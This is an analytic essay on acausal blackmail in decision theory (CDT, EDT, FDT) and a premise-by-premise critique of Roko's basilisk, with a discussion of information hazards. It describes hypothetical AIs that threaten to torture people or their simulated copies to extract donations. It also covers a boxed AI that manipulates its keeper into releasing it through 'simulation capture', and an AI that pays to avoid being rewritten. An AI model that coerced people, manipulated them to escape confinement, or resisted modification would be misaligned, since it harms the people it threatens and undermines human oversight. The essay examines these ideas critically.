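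This blackmailer gains $1,000 if her target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses. Presumably nobody would send her money without a threat, so b is zero in the threatener's formula. She can expect to profit from running the program only if the target's probability of paying is above about 99.9%, which is why she wants to be so sure of her target.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. A policy of paying costs $1,000, since she always blackmails an agent that pays. The FDT agent still refuses, even if it has received the letter and knows that she made a mistake, in which case it loses the million. Critics such as Schwarz think this is plainly the wrong choice for someone already facing blackmail.

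At an error rate above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so the FDT agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, but that is too low by the paper's own arithmetic and is probably a typo for 0.11%.) More generally, if the blackmailer always targets agents that would pay, refusing is the better policy as long as her chance of wrongly targeting a refuser is less than the demand divided by the penalty.

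Soares and Fallenstein had earlier described a similar case, which they call counterfactual blackmail. An AI has become rich by playing the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the researcher deploys the virus, the AI can prevent the crash only by sending $100 million within a day. The researcher is risk-averse and will deploy the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

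The three theories give the same answers as before, but refusing remains the better policy at much higher error rates. If the loss is exactly $150 million, the demand is two thirds of the penalty, so refusing is better unless the researcher mistakes refusers for payers more than two thirds of the time. In mechanical blackmail, one mistake in a thousand was enough to make paying better. For a given demand, the harsher the penalty, the more accurate the predictor must be for refusing to make sense.

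Followers of CDT and EDT can see that they would do better if they were known to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both would pay for a chance to commit in advance to refusing. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that a follower of CDT who is building an agent that might face this blackmail should build one that refuses, even though an agent following CDT would pay.

### XOR blackmail

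Mechanical blackmail doesn't distinguish EDT from CDT, but another case does. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. You don't know whether the rumour is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out, and also predicts whether you would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends you the letter only if exactly one of the following is true:

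- You don't have termites, and you will pay.
- You have termites, and you won't pay.

The letter explains this rule, but not which of the two statements is true. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two statements being true. If she always predicts correctly, there are four possibilities.

| | You have termites | You don't have termites |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay | No letter; you lose $1,000,000 | Letter; you lose $1,000 |
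| You would refuse | Letter; you lose $1,000,000 | No letter; you lose nothing |

The predictor controls only whether you get a letter. She can't give you termites or get rid of them, so she isn't threatening you.

An EDT agent that has received the letter knows it is in one of the two cells that contain a letter. If it pays, it is in the cell where it loses $1,000, and if it refuses, it is in the one where it loses $1,000,000. Paying would be much better news, so it pays.

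An agent following CDT refuses to pay. It already has termites or doesn't, and paying won't change that, so paying would leave it $1,000 poorer either way. An agent following FDT also refuses. The output of its decision procedure determines its row in the table but doesn't affect the column. Refusing is no worse if it has termites and $1,000 better if it doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the CDT and FDT agents by supposing that each has refused to pay, and so has found that it has termites. The CDT agent says that if it had paid, it would still have received the letter and had termites. But then the predictor would have made a mistake, and she never makes any. The FDT agent says that if it had paid, it would have had termites but wouldn't have received a letter.

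Soares and Fallenstein's version, evidential blackmail, shows how expensive EDT's answer can be. Their stock-trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a company it has invested in has a scandal that would force out the chief executive and cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then uses the same rule to decide whether to send a message asking for $100 million. An AI that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases with no scandal and $150 million in the rest, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. An AI that would refuse loses $150 million if there is a scandal and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of $0.6 million.

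Before any message arrives, an AI's policy is no evidence about whether there is a scandal. An AI that follows EDT would therefore choose to refuse if it chose its policy then. It goes wrong by waiting until it has the message, when its choice is evidence about something it can't influence.

Defenders of EDT usually answer cases like the smoking lesion with the tickle defence, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells. If you know that you have an urge to smoke, you already have the bad news about the lesion, and you learn nothing more by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help in XOR blackmail. An EDT agent pays even if it knows its own inclinations perfectly, because the connection between paying and not having termites comes from the predictor's rule. The exception is an agent that is already certain it will refuse, since EDT can't assign a value to an act with a probability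 of zero.

This makes XOR blackmail a better test of EDT than Newcomb's problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2017) notes that EDT succeeds in Newcomb's problem and in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, but fails in XOR blackmail. It announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which a philosophy journal later published (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). David Lewis had used Newcomb's problem as his example when he complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the complaint but say that Newcomb's problem doesn't demonstrate it, because other theories, including FDT, also recommend taking one box. FDT and EDT give different recommendations in XOR blackmail.

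### Blackmail from an old copy of the code

In the cases so far, an agent following CDT could protect itself by committing early enough to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein's third case, retro blackmail, is meant to show that this isn't always enough. It is the same as the market virus case, except that the researcher has a copy of the AI's original source code. After the researcher gets the copy, but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. The researcher knows this and has to predict whether the AI will rewrite itself.

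The AI would clearly be better off if it were the kind that rewrites itself so that it can't pay, because the researcher would work this out from the original code and not deploy the virus. But an AI that follows CDT doesn't rewrite itself. The researcher's prediction comes from studying the old code, which nothing the AI does now can affect. If the researcher predicts a rewrite, there will be no virus whatever the AI does. If not, the virus is coming, and the AI would rather be able to pay $100 million than be forced to lose $150 million. Rewriting itself never helps and sometimes hurts, so the AI leaves itself as it is, and the researcher deploys the virus.

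The AI might even pay to avoid being improved. If it is certain that the researcher predicted "no rewrite", it expects a rewrite to increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would then pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite.

Making the change before the researcher got hold of the code wouldn't help either. The AI could still reason that the researcher will study a copy made from its original code, and that this copy's decisions are causally separate from its own. An AI following a logical decision theory would instead reason that the copy faces the same question and will reach the same answer. If it rewrites itself, so does the copy, and anyone studying the copy will see that blackmail won't work.

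To refuse in both counterfactual blackmail and retro blackmail, an agent needs to choose a policy instead of an act and also recognize the link between its policy and the behaviour of the copy. An updateless version of CDT does only the first. It refuses in counterfactual blackmail, because it evaluates the policy of refusing as though the virus hadn't yet appeared. It still pays in retro blackmail, because it treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own policy.

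Soares and Fallenstein show how this works with a version of updateless decision theory that searches for proofs. For simplicity, they leave out the AI's chance to rewrite itself. The AI loses nothing if it isn't blackmailed, $100 million if it is blackmailed and pays, and $150 million if it is blackmailed and refuses. It starts with the best outcome and looks for a policy that provably leads to it.

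1. It considers paying. The researcher blackmails an AI that would pay, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0.
2. It considers refusing. If the AI refuses, so does the researcher's copy, and the researcher doesn't deploy the virus. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, so the AI refuses.

This defines an ideal choice but not a usable program, because no computer can determine in every case whether a proof exists. The ideal also has a weakness, which shows up in a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from an earlier writer. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The AI can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and writes 9, expecting the AI to foresee it and settle for 1, which it does.

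The AI loses here because it is the better predictor. The human only had to know that the AI would adjust to whatever number the human chose. A threatener that committed to punishing refusal without considering how the target would respond might gain a similar advantage. In retro blackmail, by contrast, refusing works because the researcher, before acting, checks what the AI will do.

### Trading without giving in to threats

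The cases above suggest that an agent can trade acausally without being vulnerable to acausal blackmail, even though both involve acting on a prediction about someone whose decision depends on one's own.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

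An FDT agent gets these results by comparing the possible outputs of its decision procedure in the same way each time, without a special rule against blackmail. Compared with being ignored, it ends up better off if it responds to a good trading partner and worse off if it responds to a blackmailer.

Yudkowsky made this point in his 2010 reply to Roko, which the Alignment Forum's article reproduces. He called it an "obvious equilibrium" to take part in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail, though he admitted that he couldn't yet prove this formally. The article distinguishes making threats from giving in to them. Some decision theories let an agent carry out acausal threats and promises in the same way they let it cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but that doesn't mean others can blackmail it.

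Suppose Bob predicts Alice's response to decide whether to threaten her. If Alice follows FDT, she can refuse to pay for the same reason as the target of mechanical blackmail. Bob would see from her code that a equals b, and that he would only lose k by adopting a policy of punishing her. If she follows CDT instead, she can't trade with Bob acausally, but she still pays him once she is convinced that he will punish her if she refuses. So an agent can be vulnerable to blackmail even if it can't trade acausally, and the ability to trade acausally doesn't by itself make an agent vulnerable to acausal blackmail.

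## Roko's 2010 argument, premise by premise

In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob could be any future agent that wants money. Roko made Bob a benevolent AI and Alice anyone who knew humanity was in danger and could have given more to protect it. He posted the argument on LessWrong on 23 July 2010 under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so most people know the argument from retellings, some of which changed it.

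### What the post contained

The day before, Roko had written about donors to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) who felt torn between giving everything they could and looking after the people they loved. His second post proposed a way to resolve that conflict, and the threat was only one part of it. The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the post's central passage and summarizes the rest. The site's editors are critical of LessWrong.

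In that passage, Roko considers what might happen if the arrival of superintelligent AI goes well. He raises the "ominous possibility" that the AI in charge has committed itself to punishing potential donors who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. People who expected the punishment would give more, making a good outcome more likely. The future might then be delightful for people who had ignored the risks and "a living hell" for many of those who had tried to reduce them, perhaps the less generous half.

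Roko's way out relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. His plan was to buy a lottery ticket and commit to donating any winnings to AI research. In some branch you would win and donate the money, which Roko thought would count as keeping your side of the bargain. But you would win in only a tiny share of branches, so the average donation across all branches would probably be less than the price of the ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, Roko answered "sure".

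Some of these ideas came from other people. Armstrong had written about acausal blackmail that March. According to RationalWiki's article, people at the Singularity Institute, where Roko was an intern, were discussing something like the basilisk by July.

### The goal Roko assumed for the AI

Roko assumed that the AI would pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Any list of human values that programmers wrote would probably leave out something important. An AI pursuing CEV would instead work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree. For example, if you ask for a glass of water without knowing that the water is contaminated, someone who cares about your extrapolated volition won't give it to you.

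Nobody knows how to build such an AI. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gives CEV as an example of an ideal way to give an AI good values, but says such solutions may be very difficult to implement. Yudkowsky himself described CEV as "obsolete as of 2004", though people were still discussing it as a plan in 2010.

Roko argued that an AI with this goal might still torture people. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". A utilitarian judges an act by its effect on everyone's total welfare. If threatening a few thousand donors reduced the risk of a catastrophe that would kill billions, a utilitarian might accept having to punish some of them.

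CEV isn't the same as utilitarianism, though. If people would still object to torture after thinking it through, an AI pursuing CEV would object too. Roko therefore has to assume either that people's considered wishes are utilitarian or that the designers would fail to build what they intended. Yudkowsky later said it had been obvious to him that no AI pursuing CEV would do what Roko described.

### The seven premises

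Roko didn't number his premises, but one can reconstruct the argument as follows.

1. A powerful AI will exist. Roko only discussed what might happen if one did and things went well. RationalWiki's editors describe the AI as "hypothetical, but inevitable", which is a stronger claim than he needed.
2. It will want to have existed sooner. In the central passage, what the AI wants is for a good outcome to have been more likely. RationalWiki's summary puts this in terms of speed: more than 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could have saved them if it had arrived earlier.
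3. It will reason acausally. Roko stated this as a condition, writing that an AI pursuing CEV might make the threat if it were "an acausal decision-maker". He was drawing on *Timeless Decision Theory*, in which Yudkowsky had put off giving a formal algorithm.
4. It can tell who foresaw it and did not help. Roko took this for granted. Financial records might show who gave how much, but the AI would also need evidence of what each person had known.
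5. Its policy can influence those people now. Roko said that the prospect of punishment would act as an incentive. To anyone who doubted that people would take it seriously enough, he replied that one person at the Singularity Institute was already having nightmares about it. But the AI gains nothing from nightmares unless the person who has them also gives more.
6. Punishing them, or copies of them, is a harm they should count as their own. Roko's donors might live to see the AI, in which case it could punish them in person. The copies matter more in later retellings.
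7. The gain outweighs the cost. This is what Roko's remark about utilitarianism amounts to. Critics reply that punishing anyone after the fact would gain the AI nothing.

Later retellings made the seventh premise harder to defend by making the punishment worse. In Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the AI threatens to torture a copy of your mind for "billions of subjective years". A selfish AI might not care about that suffering, but a benevolent one has to count it as a reason against the punishment.

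If each of the 150,000 people who die in a day would otherwise have lived another 50 years, an AI that arrived a day earlier would save 7.5 million years of human life. To justify torturing people for a billion years each, the threat would have to bring the AI forward by more than four months for every person punished, even if a year of agony is only as bad as a year of ordinary life is good. A milder punishment would be easier for a utilitarian to justify, but less frightening.

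### Why thinking about the argument is supposed to matter

Roko suggested that the AI would be even more likely to punish people who had wondered whether it would. This follows from the earlier formula for when a threat is worth making. The AI's policy can't change what someone does if they have never imagined being punished, so a equals b for them, but a may be higher than b for someone who has imagined it.

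He also thought that people who had considered the argument would be better at simulating the AI's reasoning. They would be more like Alice, who foresees Bob's threat by working through his code. The more accurately they could predict the AI, the more its policy would influence what they did.

Donors can't easily escape by giving a bit more. Roko pointed out that someone who donates more to avoid punishment shows that the prospect of punishment affects them, which gives the AI more reason to threaten them. Anyone who responds to the threat but gives less than everything seems to be in the worst position.

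But the same reasoning undermines part of Roko's claim. He said the AI might punish donors who merely knew about existential risks. Many of them would never have considered that a benevolent AI might punish them for being stingy, so the threat couldn't have made them give more. By Roko's logic, the AI would have a reason to punish them only if it couldn't distinguish them from people who had foreseen the punishment. Hearing the argument isn't enough either. If someone hears it, finds it silly and donates what they would have donated anyway, a still equals b.

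### What Roko concluded

Roko concluded that people should not build an AI that would behave like this. In the comments, he proposed replacing CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who try to reduce existential risks.

Roko concluded that nobody should ever build the AI, because it would torture people who didn't donate to its development. People often start from the same premise but describe the argument as a reason to donate. RationalWiki's editors, for example, compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God to be on the safe side, and say it suggests giving money to develop such an AI. Rob Bensinger (2015) pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that this gets Roko's conclusion backwards.

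When a commenter called Gerard said that threats of torture would be more likely to send a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute than to bring in money, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob". Bensinger also noted that the websites reporting that people used the argument to ask for donations never gave an example.

Bensinger is right about the conclusion, but judging by the lottery tickets, Roko also thought that donors should do something about the threat in the meantime. The two recommendations are compatible. You may have a reason to placate the AI if you can't stop others from building it, even though nobody would need to if everyone could agree not to build it.

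Commenters on Bensinger's post disagreed about which part of the AI's design caused the problem. One summarized Roko's argument as saying that CEV is dangerous because it is utilitarian, and utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good. Others replied that the argument also needed acausal reasoning, because an AI following CDT wouldn't punish anyone after the fact. They seem to be right about this threat. The AI's designers could therefore prevent it by changing either the AI's goal or its decision theory, and Roko proposed changing the goal.

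### Why anyone would fear for a copy

The AI can't punish donors who died before anyone built it. According to RationalWiki, the AI in Roko's post might get around this by simulating people, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulation for it. So the simulated copies don't seem to be purely an invention of later writers, though Chivers and others made them much more prominent.

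A threat against a copy works only if the original cares what happens to the copy. Many people who worried about the basilisk thought of a mind as a pattern of information that could run on a computer as well as in a brain. If that is correct, a perfect copy of you is just as much you as the person reading this, and torturing it after your death would amount to bringing you back to life and torturing you. RationalWiki attributes this view to Yudkowsky and traces it to a 1990s mailing list.

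Others find the threat baffling. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (West Coast Stat Views, 2026) asks readers to imagine hearing that someone may build a simulation and torture a character based on them. The blogger concedes that this would be unsettling if simulated characters could feel anything, but doesn't see why it should matter much that one of them has the reader's name.

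One argument for this is that you and the copy would have different experiences. You would not feel its pain, and once the torture began, its state of mind would differ from any you had ever been in. But you will also have experiences tomorrow that you aren't having today, and you would still be afraid if you expected to be tortured tomorrow. Defenders of the copy view can say that a copy that picks up where you left off is related to you in the same way as your future self. This defence is weaker for a copy the AI has to piece together from old records, because it may only be a person similar to you.

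RationalWiki goes too far in claiming that the whole argument becomes meaningless if you don't regard the copy as yourself. In an example from its own article, Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, imagined an AI called Egbert that will torture puppies unless a man called Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. The threat can work without Tom identifying with the puppies, as long as he cares about them and believes that Egbert will carry it out. In the same way, a donor who cares about strangers might give money to spare a copy from torture while regarding it as someone else, but would then have no reason to care more about the copy than about any other victim.

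If a perfect copy of you is you, the AI could hurt you whether or not you believed this. But if you are convinced, even wrongly, that the copy is a stranger, and you care little about strangers, threatening the copy won't change what you do, so the AI has no reason to threaten it.

### Whether you could be the copy

Another version of the threat makes you doubt whether you are the original or the copy, so it doesn't depend on whether a copy of you is you. RationalWiki's editors credit this idea to Armstrong's February 2010 post "The AI in a box boxes you" and say that Roko didn't use it.

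In this scenario, an AI confined to a computer asks you to let it out. It says that if you refuse, it will create a million simulations of you, each having your exact current experience, and torture those that refuse. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) calls this sort of tactic "simulation capture". If you should give equal weight to being any of the million and one versions of you, then you are almost certainly a simulation. Even a follower of CDT would then have to take the threat seriously, because refusing would cause your own torture, which gives you an ordinary selfish reason to do what the AI wants.

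A simulated donor's money is useless to the AI, so it benefits only if the real donor, who cannot tell whether they are real or simulated, also gives.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong post, tries to extend this to Roko's case without any blackmail. Suppose you are wondering whether to help create simulated people who will ask themselves the same question and suffer if they answer no. If you answer no, you could be one of those people, created by someone who answered yes. The author thinks this was Roko's original argument, a view that conflicts with RationalWiki's account.

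The author then argues that merely asking the question is evidence that you are in a simulation. Suppose that one person in 10,000 ever asks it in the ordinary world, while almost everyone does in a universe full of such simulations. If you reason as though you were a random member of the population, asking it multiplies your odds of being in the simulated universe by about 10,000. An initial estimate of one in a million would rise to about 1%.

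The author had doubts about this. Each universe contains exactly one person who is you, so perhaps you can't infer which universe you are in from the number of other people asking the question. The reasoning also raises the probability of any universe full of people who share your present thoughts, whatever the reason they were created. A universe where the simulators punish everyone who answers yes would get the same boost of 10,000, so you can't use the evidence to work out which answer is safer.

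As RationalWiki points out, the AI also couldn't rule out being in a simulation that a more powerful AI was running to see whether it would torture people. If it could be punished for torturing them, it would have a reason not to.

### How the premises multiply

The argument requires all seven premises to be true. The probability of that is the probability of the first premise multiplied by the probability of each later premise, given that all the earlier ones are true. If each of these seven probabilities is 50%, the result is 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128 (about 0.78%). The 50% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

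| Probability of each premise, given the ones before it | Probability that all seven are true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 48% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 50% | 0.78% |
| 10% | 0.00001% |

A single weak premise can lower the argument's probability as much as seven doubtful ones. If six premises are each 90% likely and the seventh is 1% likely, multiplying the seven probabilities gives about 0.53%.

The premises also depend on each other. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the AI can tell who foresaw it, and a 50% chance that its policy can influence them. Both depend on how well the AI can understand particular people, so if it can do one it can probably do the other. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. If the chance of influence rises to 90% when the AI can identify the right people, the chance of both is 45%, and the chance that all seven premises hold rises from 0.78%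 to 1.4%.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the argument. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) counts at least four premises that are nearly unique to LessWrong, while RationalWiki's list of required assumptions has about twelve entries. At 50% each, four premises give 6.25% and twelve give about 0.02%, but listing more premises doesn't make the argument 256 times less likely. A premise that combines several doubtful claims should get a lower probability than one that doesn't, so assigning probabilities requires examining the content of each premise.

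Roko's own probability estimates were not especially high. In the post, he addressed readers who thought the probability was only 1%, and some months later he wrote of "1/500 type numbers". He worried anyway because he thought the punishment would be very bad.

Suppose that giving away all your disposable income would reduce your welfare by 100 units and would certainly protect you. At a probability of 1 in 128, giving is worthwhile if the punishment would reduce your welfare by more than 12,800 units. At 1 in 500, the threshold is 50,000 units. If there is no limit to how bad the punishment could be, then for any probability above zero, some punishment is bad enough to make giving worthwhile. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises therefore can't by itself determine whether giving is worthwhile if the stakes are unlimited. The same difficulty arises in a puzzle called Pascal's mugging.

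## Why the idea is called dangerous only if correct, and what harm is on record

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post although he thought its argument was wrong. He later explained that nobody should expose people to a possibly harmful idea that can't do them any good, however unlikely the idea is to be correct. Judging whether he was right requires separating the harm an idea can do only if it is correct from the harm it can do regardless.

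### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Falsely claiming that a carcinogenic drug is safe also endangers people, but Bostrom excludes false information because many of the ways it harms people are obvious.

He lists more than thirty types of hazard, without trying to say how common or serious they are. Most of the familiar ones help somebody hurt others. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The general idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable developer can work out the details. Pointing out which of many known weapons would do the most damage is an attention hazard, because it saves an attacker from having to search.

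Sometimes, though, the person at risk is the one who has the information. Bostrom calls it a "commitment hazard" when learning something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action. One of his examples is blackmail, where the target becomes vulnerable only by learning of the threat. Another is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't tell when to swerve, which gives the other driver a good reason to give way.

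Bostrom also describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", where someone becomes your enemy because of what you know. When Stalin's wife killed herself in 1932, officials attributed her death to appendicitis, and the people who had found the body were in grave danger. A court later sentenced to death two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate, in a trial allegedly about something else.

If Roko's argument is sound, it is closer to a commitment hazard. The AI threatens a donor because her knowledge of it allows the threat to influence what she does, not because she poses any danger to it.

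Roko's argument supposedly harms even well-meaning readers, by making them worth threatening. Plans for a weapon are also dangerous only if correct, in a sense, since a bomb built from faulty plans may not go off. But the plans hurt people only if someone builds the bomb and uses it, and reading them doesn't make the reader a target.

This makes the argument hard to check and hard to warn people about. The only way to check Roko's argument is to think it through, which exposes you to the threat if the argument is sound. You also can't explain what is dangerous about the basilisk without passing on the argument, and if you say only that there is an idea people shouldn't look up, some of them will look it up. With plans for a bomb, an engineer can check them without hurting anyone, and you can announce that they have been published without passing them on.

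A commenter on Bensinger's post noted that the chemistry of nerve gas isn't very secret, but that learning it means reading many biochemistry textbooks. Roko's argument, by contrast, fits into a paragraph. But if an AI can threaten only people who have modelled its reasoning in detail, as Yudkowsky believed, reading a paragraph isn't enough to put anyone at risk.

The name "basilisk" suggests a simpler danger than the one in Roko's argument. According to the Alignment Forum's article, David Langford introduced this use of the word in "BLIT", a 1988 science fiction story about an image that harms anyone who sees it. Such an image isn't true or false, and it harms people whatever they believe. Roko's argument can lead to punishment only through the reader's own reasoning and a threatener that doesn't exist yet.

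### Three kinds of harm

Someone who calls the basilisk dangerous might mean that a future AI will punish people for having heard of it, that the idea causes distress, or that people will do bad things because they believe it.

| Harm | Does the argument have to be sound? | Who is at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment by a threatener | Yes | Hearers who respond to the threat, and any the threatener can't tell apart from them |
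| Distress | No | Hearers who find the argument frightening |
| Bad acts by believers | No | Anyone the believers affect, including themselves |

Let s be the chance that the argument is sound, H the harm that publishing it does if it is sound, and D the harm that publishing it does whether or not it is sound. The expected harm of publishing is then

sH + D.

Only the alleged harm, sH, depends on the idea being correct, so this term is zero if the argument is certainly unsound. Distress and bad acts belong to D, which would remain even then.

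Suppose H is 1,000,000 units and D is 50. If each of Roko's seven premises has a 50% chance, s is 1 in 128, so sH is about 7,800 and D hardly matters. If s is one in a million, sH is 1, and nearly all of the expected harm is distress and bad behaviour. sH and D are equal when s is D/H, or 1 in 20,000.

People can therefore agree that publishing the argument is harmful and still disagree about what to do next. Someone worried about sH wants as few people as possible to think about the argument, while someone worried about D may want everyone who has heard it to hear what is wrong with it.

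Bostrom's restriction to true information doesn't quite match this division. He imagines a man who believes that everything in a scripture is literally true and is determined to do whatever it commands, but doesn't know that it commands people to drink sea water. Telling him about this command gives him true information, but he comes to harm because of a false belief he already had. Bostrom calls this an ideological hazard.

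In the same way, an accurate report of what Roko argued is true information even if Roko was wrong. It could harm someone who already believed, for example, that a superintelligence would punish anyone it had an excuse to punish. So part of D can count as an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, even though it isn't hazardous if true.

### Yudkowsky's reply and his later account

The Alignment Forum's article reproduces Yudkowsky's furious reply to Roko. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, since only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. He also advised ignoring such threats.

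He said he removed the post because it might give people "horrible nightmares" and because it might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against anyone foolish enough to think about them in detail. The nightmares are part of D, and the blackmail is part of H.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone that foolish knew enough detail to be at risk, and he wasn't sure he knew enough himself. But he also wrote that "you have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", so a reader could easily conclude that he thought Roko had come up with one.

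His instruction was also hard to follow, because telling people not to think about something tends to make them think about it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes someone who compared the argument to a grown-up version of The Game, which you lose whenever you remember you are playing it.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic from LessWrong. The ban lasted about five years. It was no longer in effect when Bensinger wrote about it in 2015, although moderators could still remove particularly poor discussions.

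Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko out of shock. Roko thought he had discovered an idea that would make future AIs torture people for thinking about it, and he had immediately posted it on the public internet. By Roko's own reasoning, this endangered everyone who read the post. Yudkowsky said he had never believed Roko's version, but it had reminded him of a large class of similar ideas, and he was afraid that some unknown variant might work.

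On this account, the relevant s is the chance that at least one version of the argument is sound, which could be much higher than the chance that Roko's is. If there are 20 variants and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being sound, there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one is. But variants of an argument tend to share its weaknesses. All 20 might depend on an AI carrying out a threat after the threat had stopped being useful, in which case they all fail if no AI would do that. With a shared weakness like this, the chance that at least one is sound may be barely above 0.5%.

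Yudkowsky also said that the idea's probability was irrelevant because it had no upside for anybody. If publishing has no benefit, it is a bad idea whenever sH + D is above zero. Roko did see a benefit, however, because he was warning people not to build a certain kind of AI. That warning is useful only if the argument is sound, so its expected benefit is sB, where B is the benefit if it is. Publishing then does more harm than good if

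s(H − B) + D > 0.

If s is tiny, the warning is worth almost nothing, and the distress D is enough on its own to support Yudkowsky's conclusion. If s is large, it matters whether B is greater than H. Even then, Roko could have got much of the benefit by writing privately to the few people who were thinking of building such an AI.

An unsound argument can also have some value. Bensinger described the post as an unsuccessful but imaginative attempt to work out what current theories of rationality imply. Anything people learn from it should count against D.

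Yudkowsky gave this explanation after years of criticism, so it isn't independent evidence of what he thought in 2010. But it is consistent with his original comment, in which he said only that Roko had "potentially" given superintelligences a motive, and doubted that anyone knew enough to be vulnerable to the threat.

### How the ban spread the idea

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that people on the forum accepted Roko's argument, and assured readers, "Yes they really do believe that." The passage grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the subject for several years because people on LessWrong couldn't discuss the argument there. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says the name dates to early 2011 but began trending on Google only in late 2012.

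In 2014, the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate ran an article by David Auerbach called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach argued that Yudkowsky censored the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the AI to exist. According to Auerbach, people committed to timeless decision theory make the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, but people who reject the theories behind the basilisk have nothing to fear.

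Calling the idea "dangerous only if correct" is different from calling it dangerous only if believed. A threatener needs people who take the threat seriously, but the punishment also requires a threatener that will carry it out, and believing in one doesn't bring it into existence. Someone who believes an unsound version of the argument may be distressed by it without being in danger of the punishment.

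Rejecting timeless decision theory offers little protection either, since even a follower of causal decision theory gives in, as Alice did, if she is convinced of the threat.

Auerbach claimed that at least some members of LessWrong believed everything the argument required. Bensinger objected that Auerbach had glossed over how many did, if any. According to the Alignment Forum's article, none of the outlets that repeated this sort of claim offered any evidence except the moderation. The ban was therefore outsiders' main reason to think that LessWrong users believed the argument, and it kept those users from saying on their own site that they didn't.

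In his 2011 paper, Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, partly because people who notice the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also writes that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to carry on as though it didn't exist.

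Both H and D grow with the number of people who hear the argument, so a ban is useful only if it makes the audience smaller. Suppose 10,000 people would have read Roko's post if Yudkowsky had left it up. Deleting it prevents about nine tenths of the harm if only 1,000 people read it as a result. But if the ban makes the argument famous and a million people hear it, the harm is about a hundred times greater than if he had left the post up.

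The basilisk became famous, but it is only one case. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that nobody hears about censorship when it works. On Reddit, moderators can remove comments without the author noticing, and the commenter said that a bot had removed every post about Tesla from the site's technology forum for over a year before anyone found out. Yudkowsky removed a post that people had already read, after rebuking its author in public. (Another commenter suspected that he had done this for publicity, but LessWrong had no advertising, and the publicity was bad.)

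The basilisk may also have harmed research on AI risk. Bostrom notes that able academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks for fear of being mistaken for cranks themselves, which he calls a signalling hazard. According to the Alignment Forum's article, the basilisk may similarly put off conventional computer scientists, though it may also attract people who like unorthodox ideas.

### Whether to publish a rebuttal

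Explaining the flaw in the argument can reassure people who are afraid of it, which reduces D. But it also shows everyone which part of the argument needs repair. Someone might then find a version that works, which would increase s.

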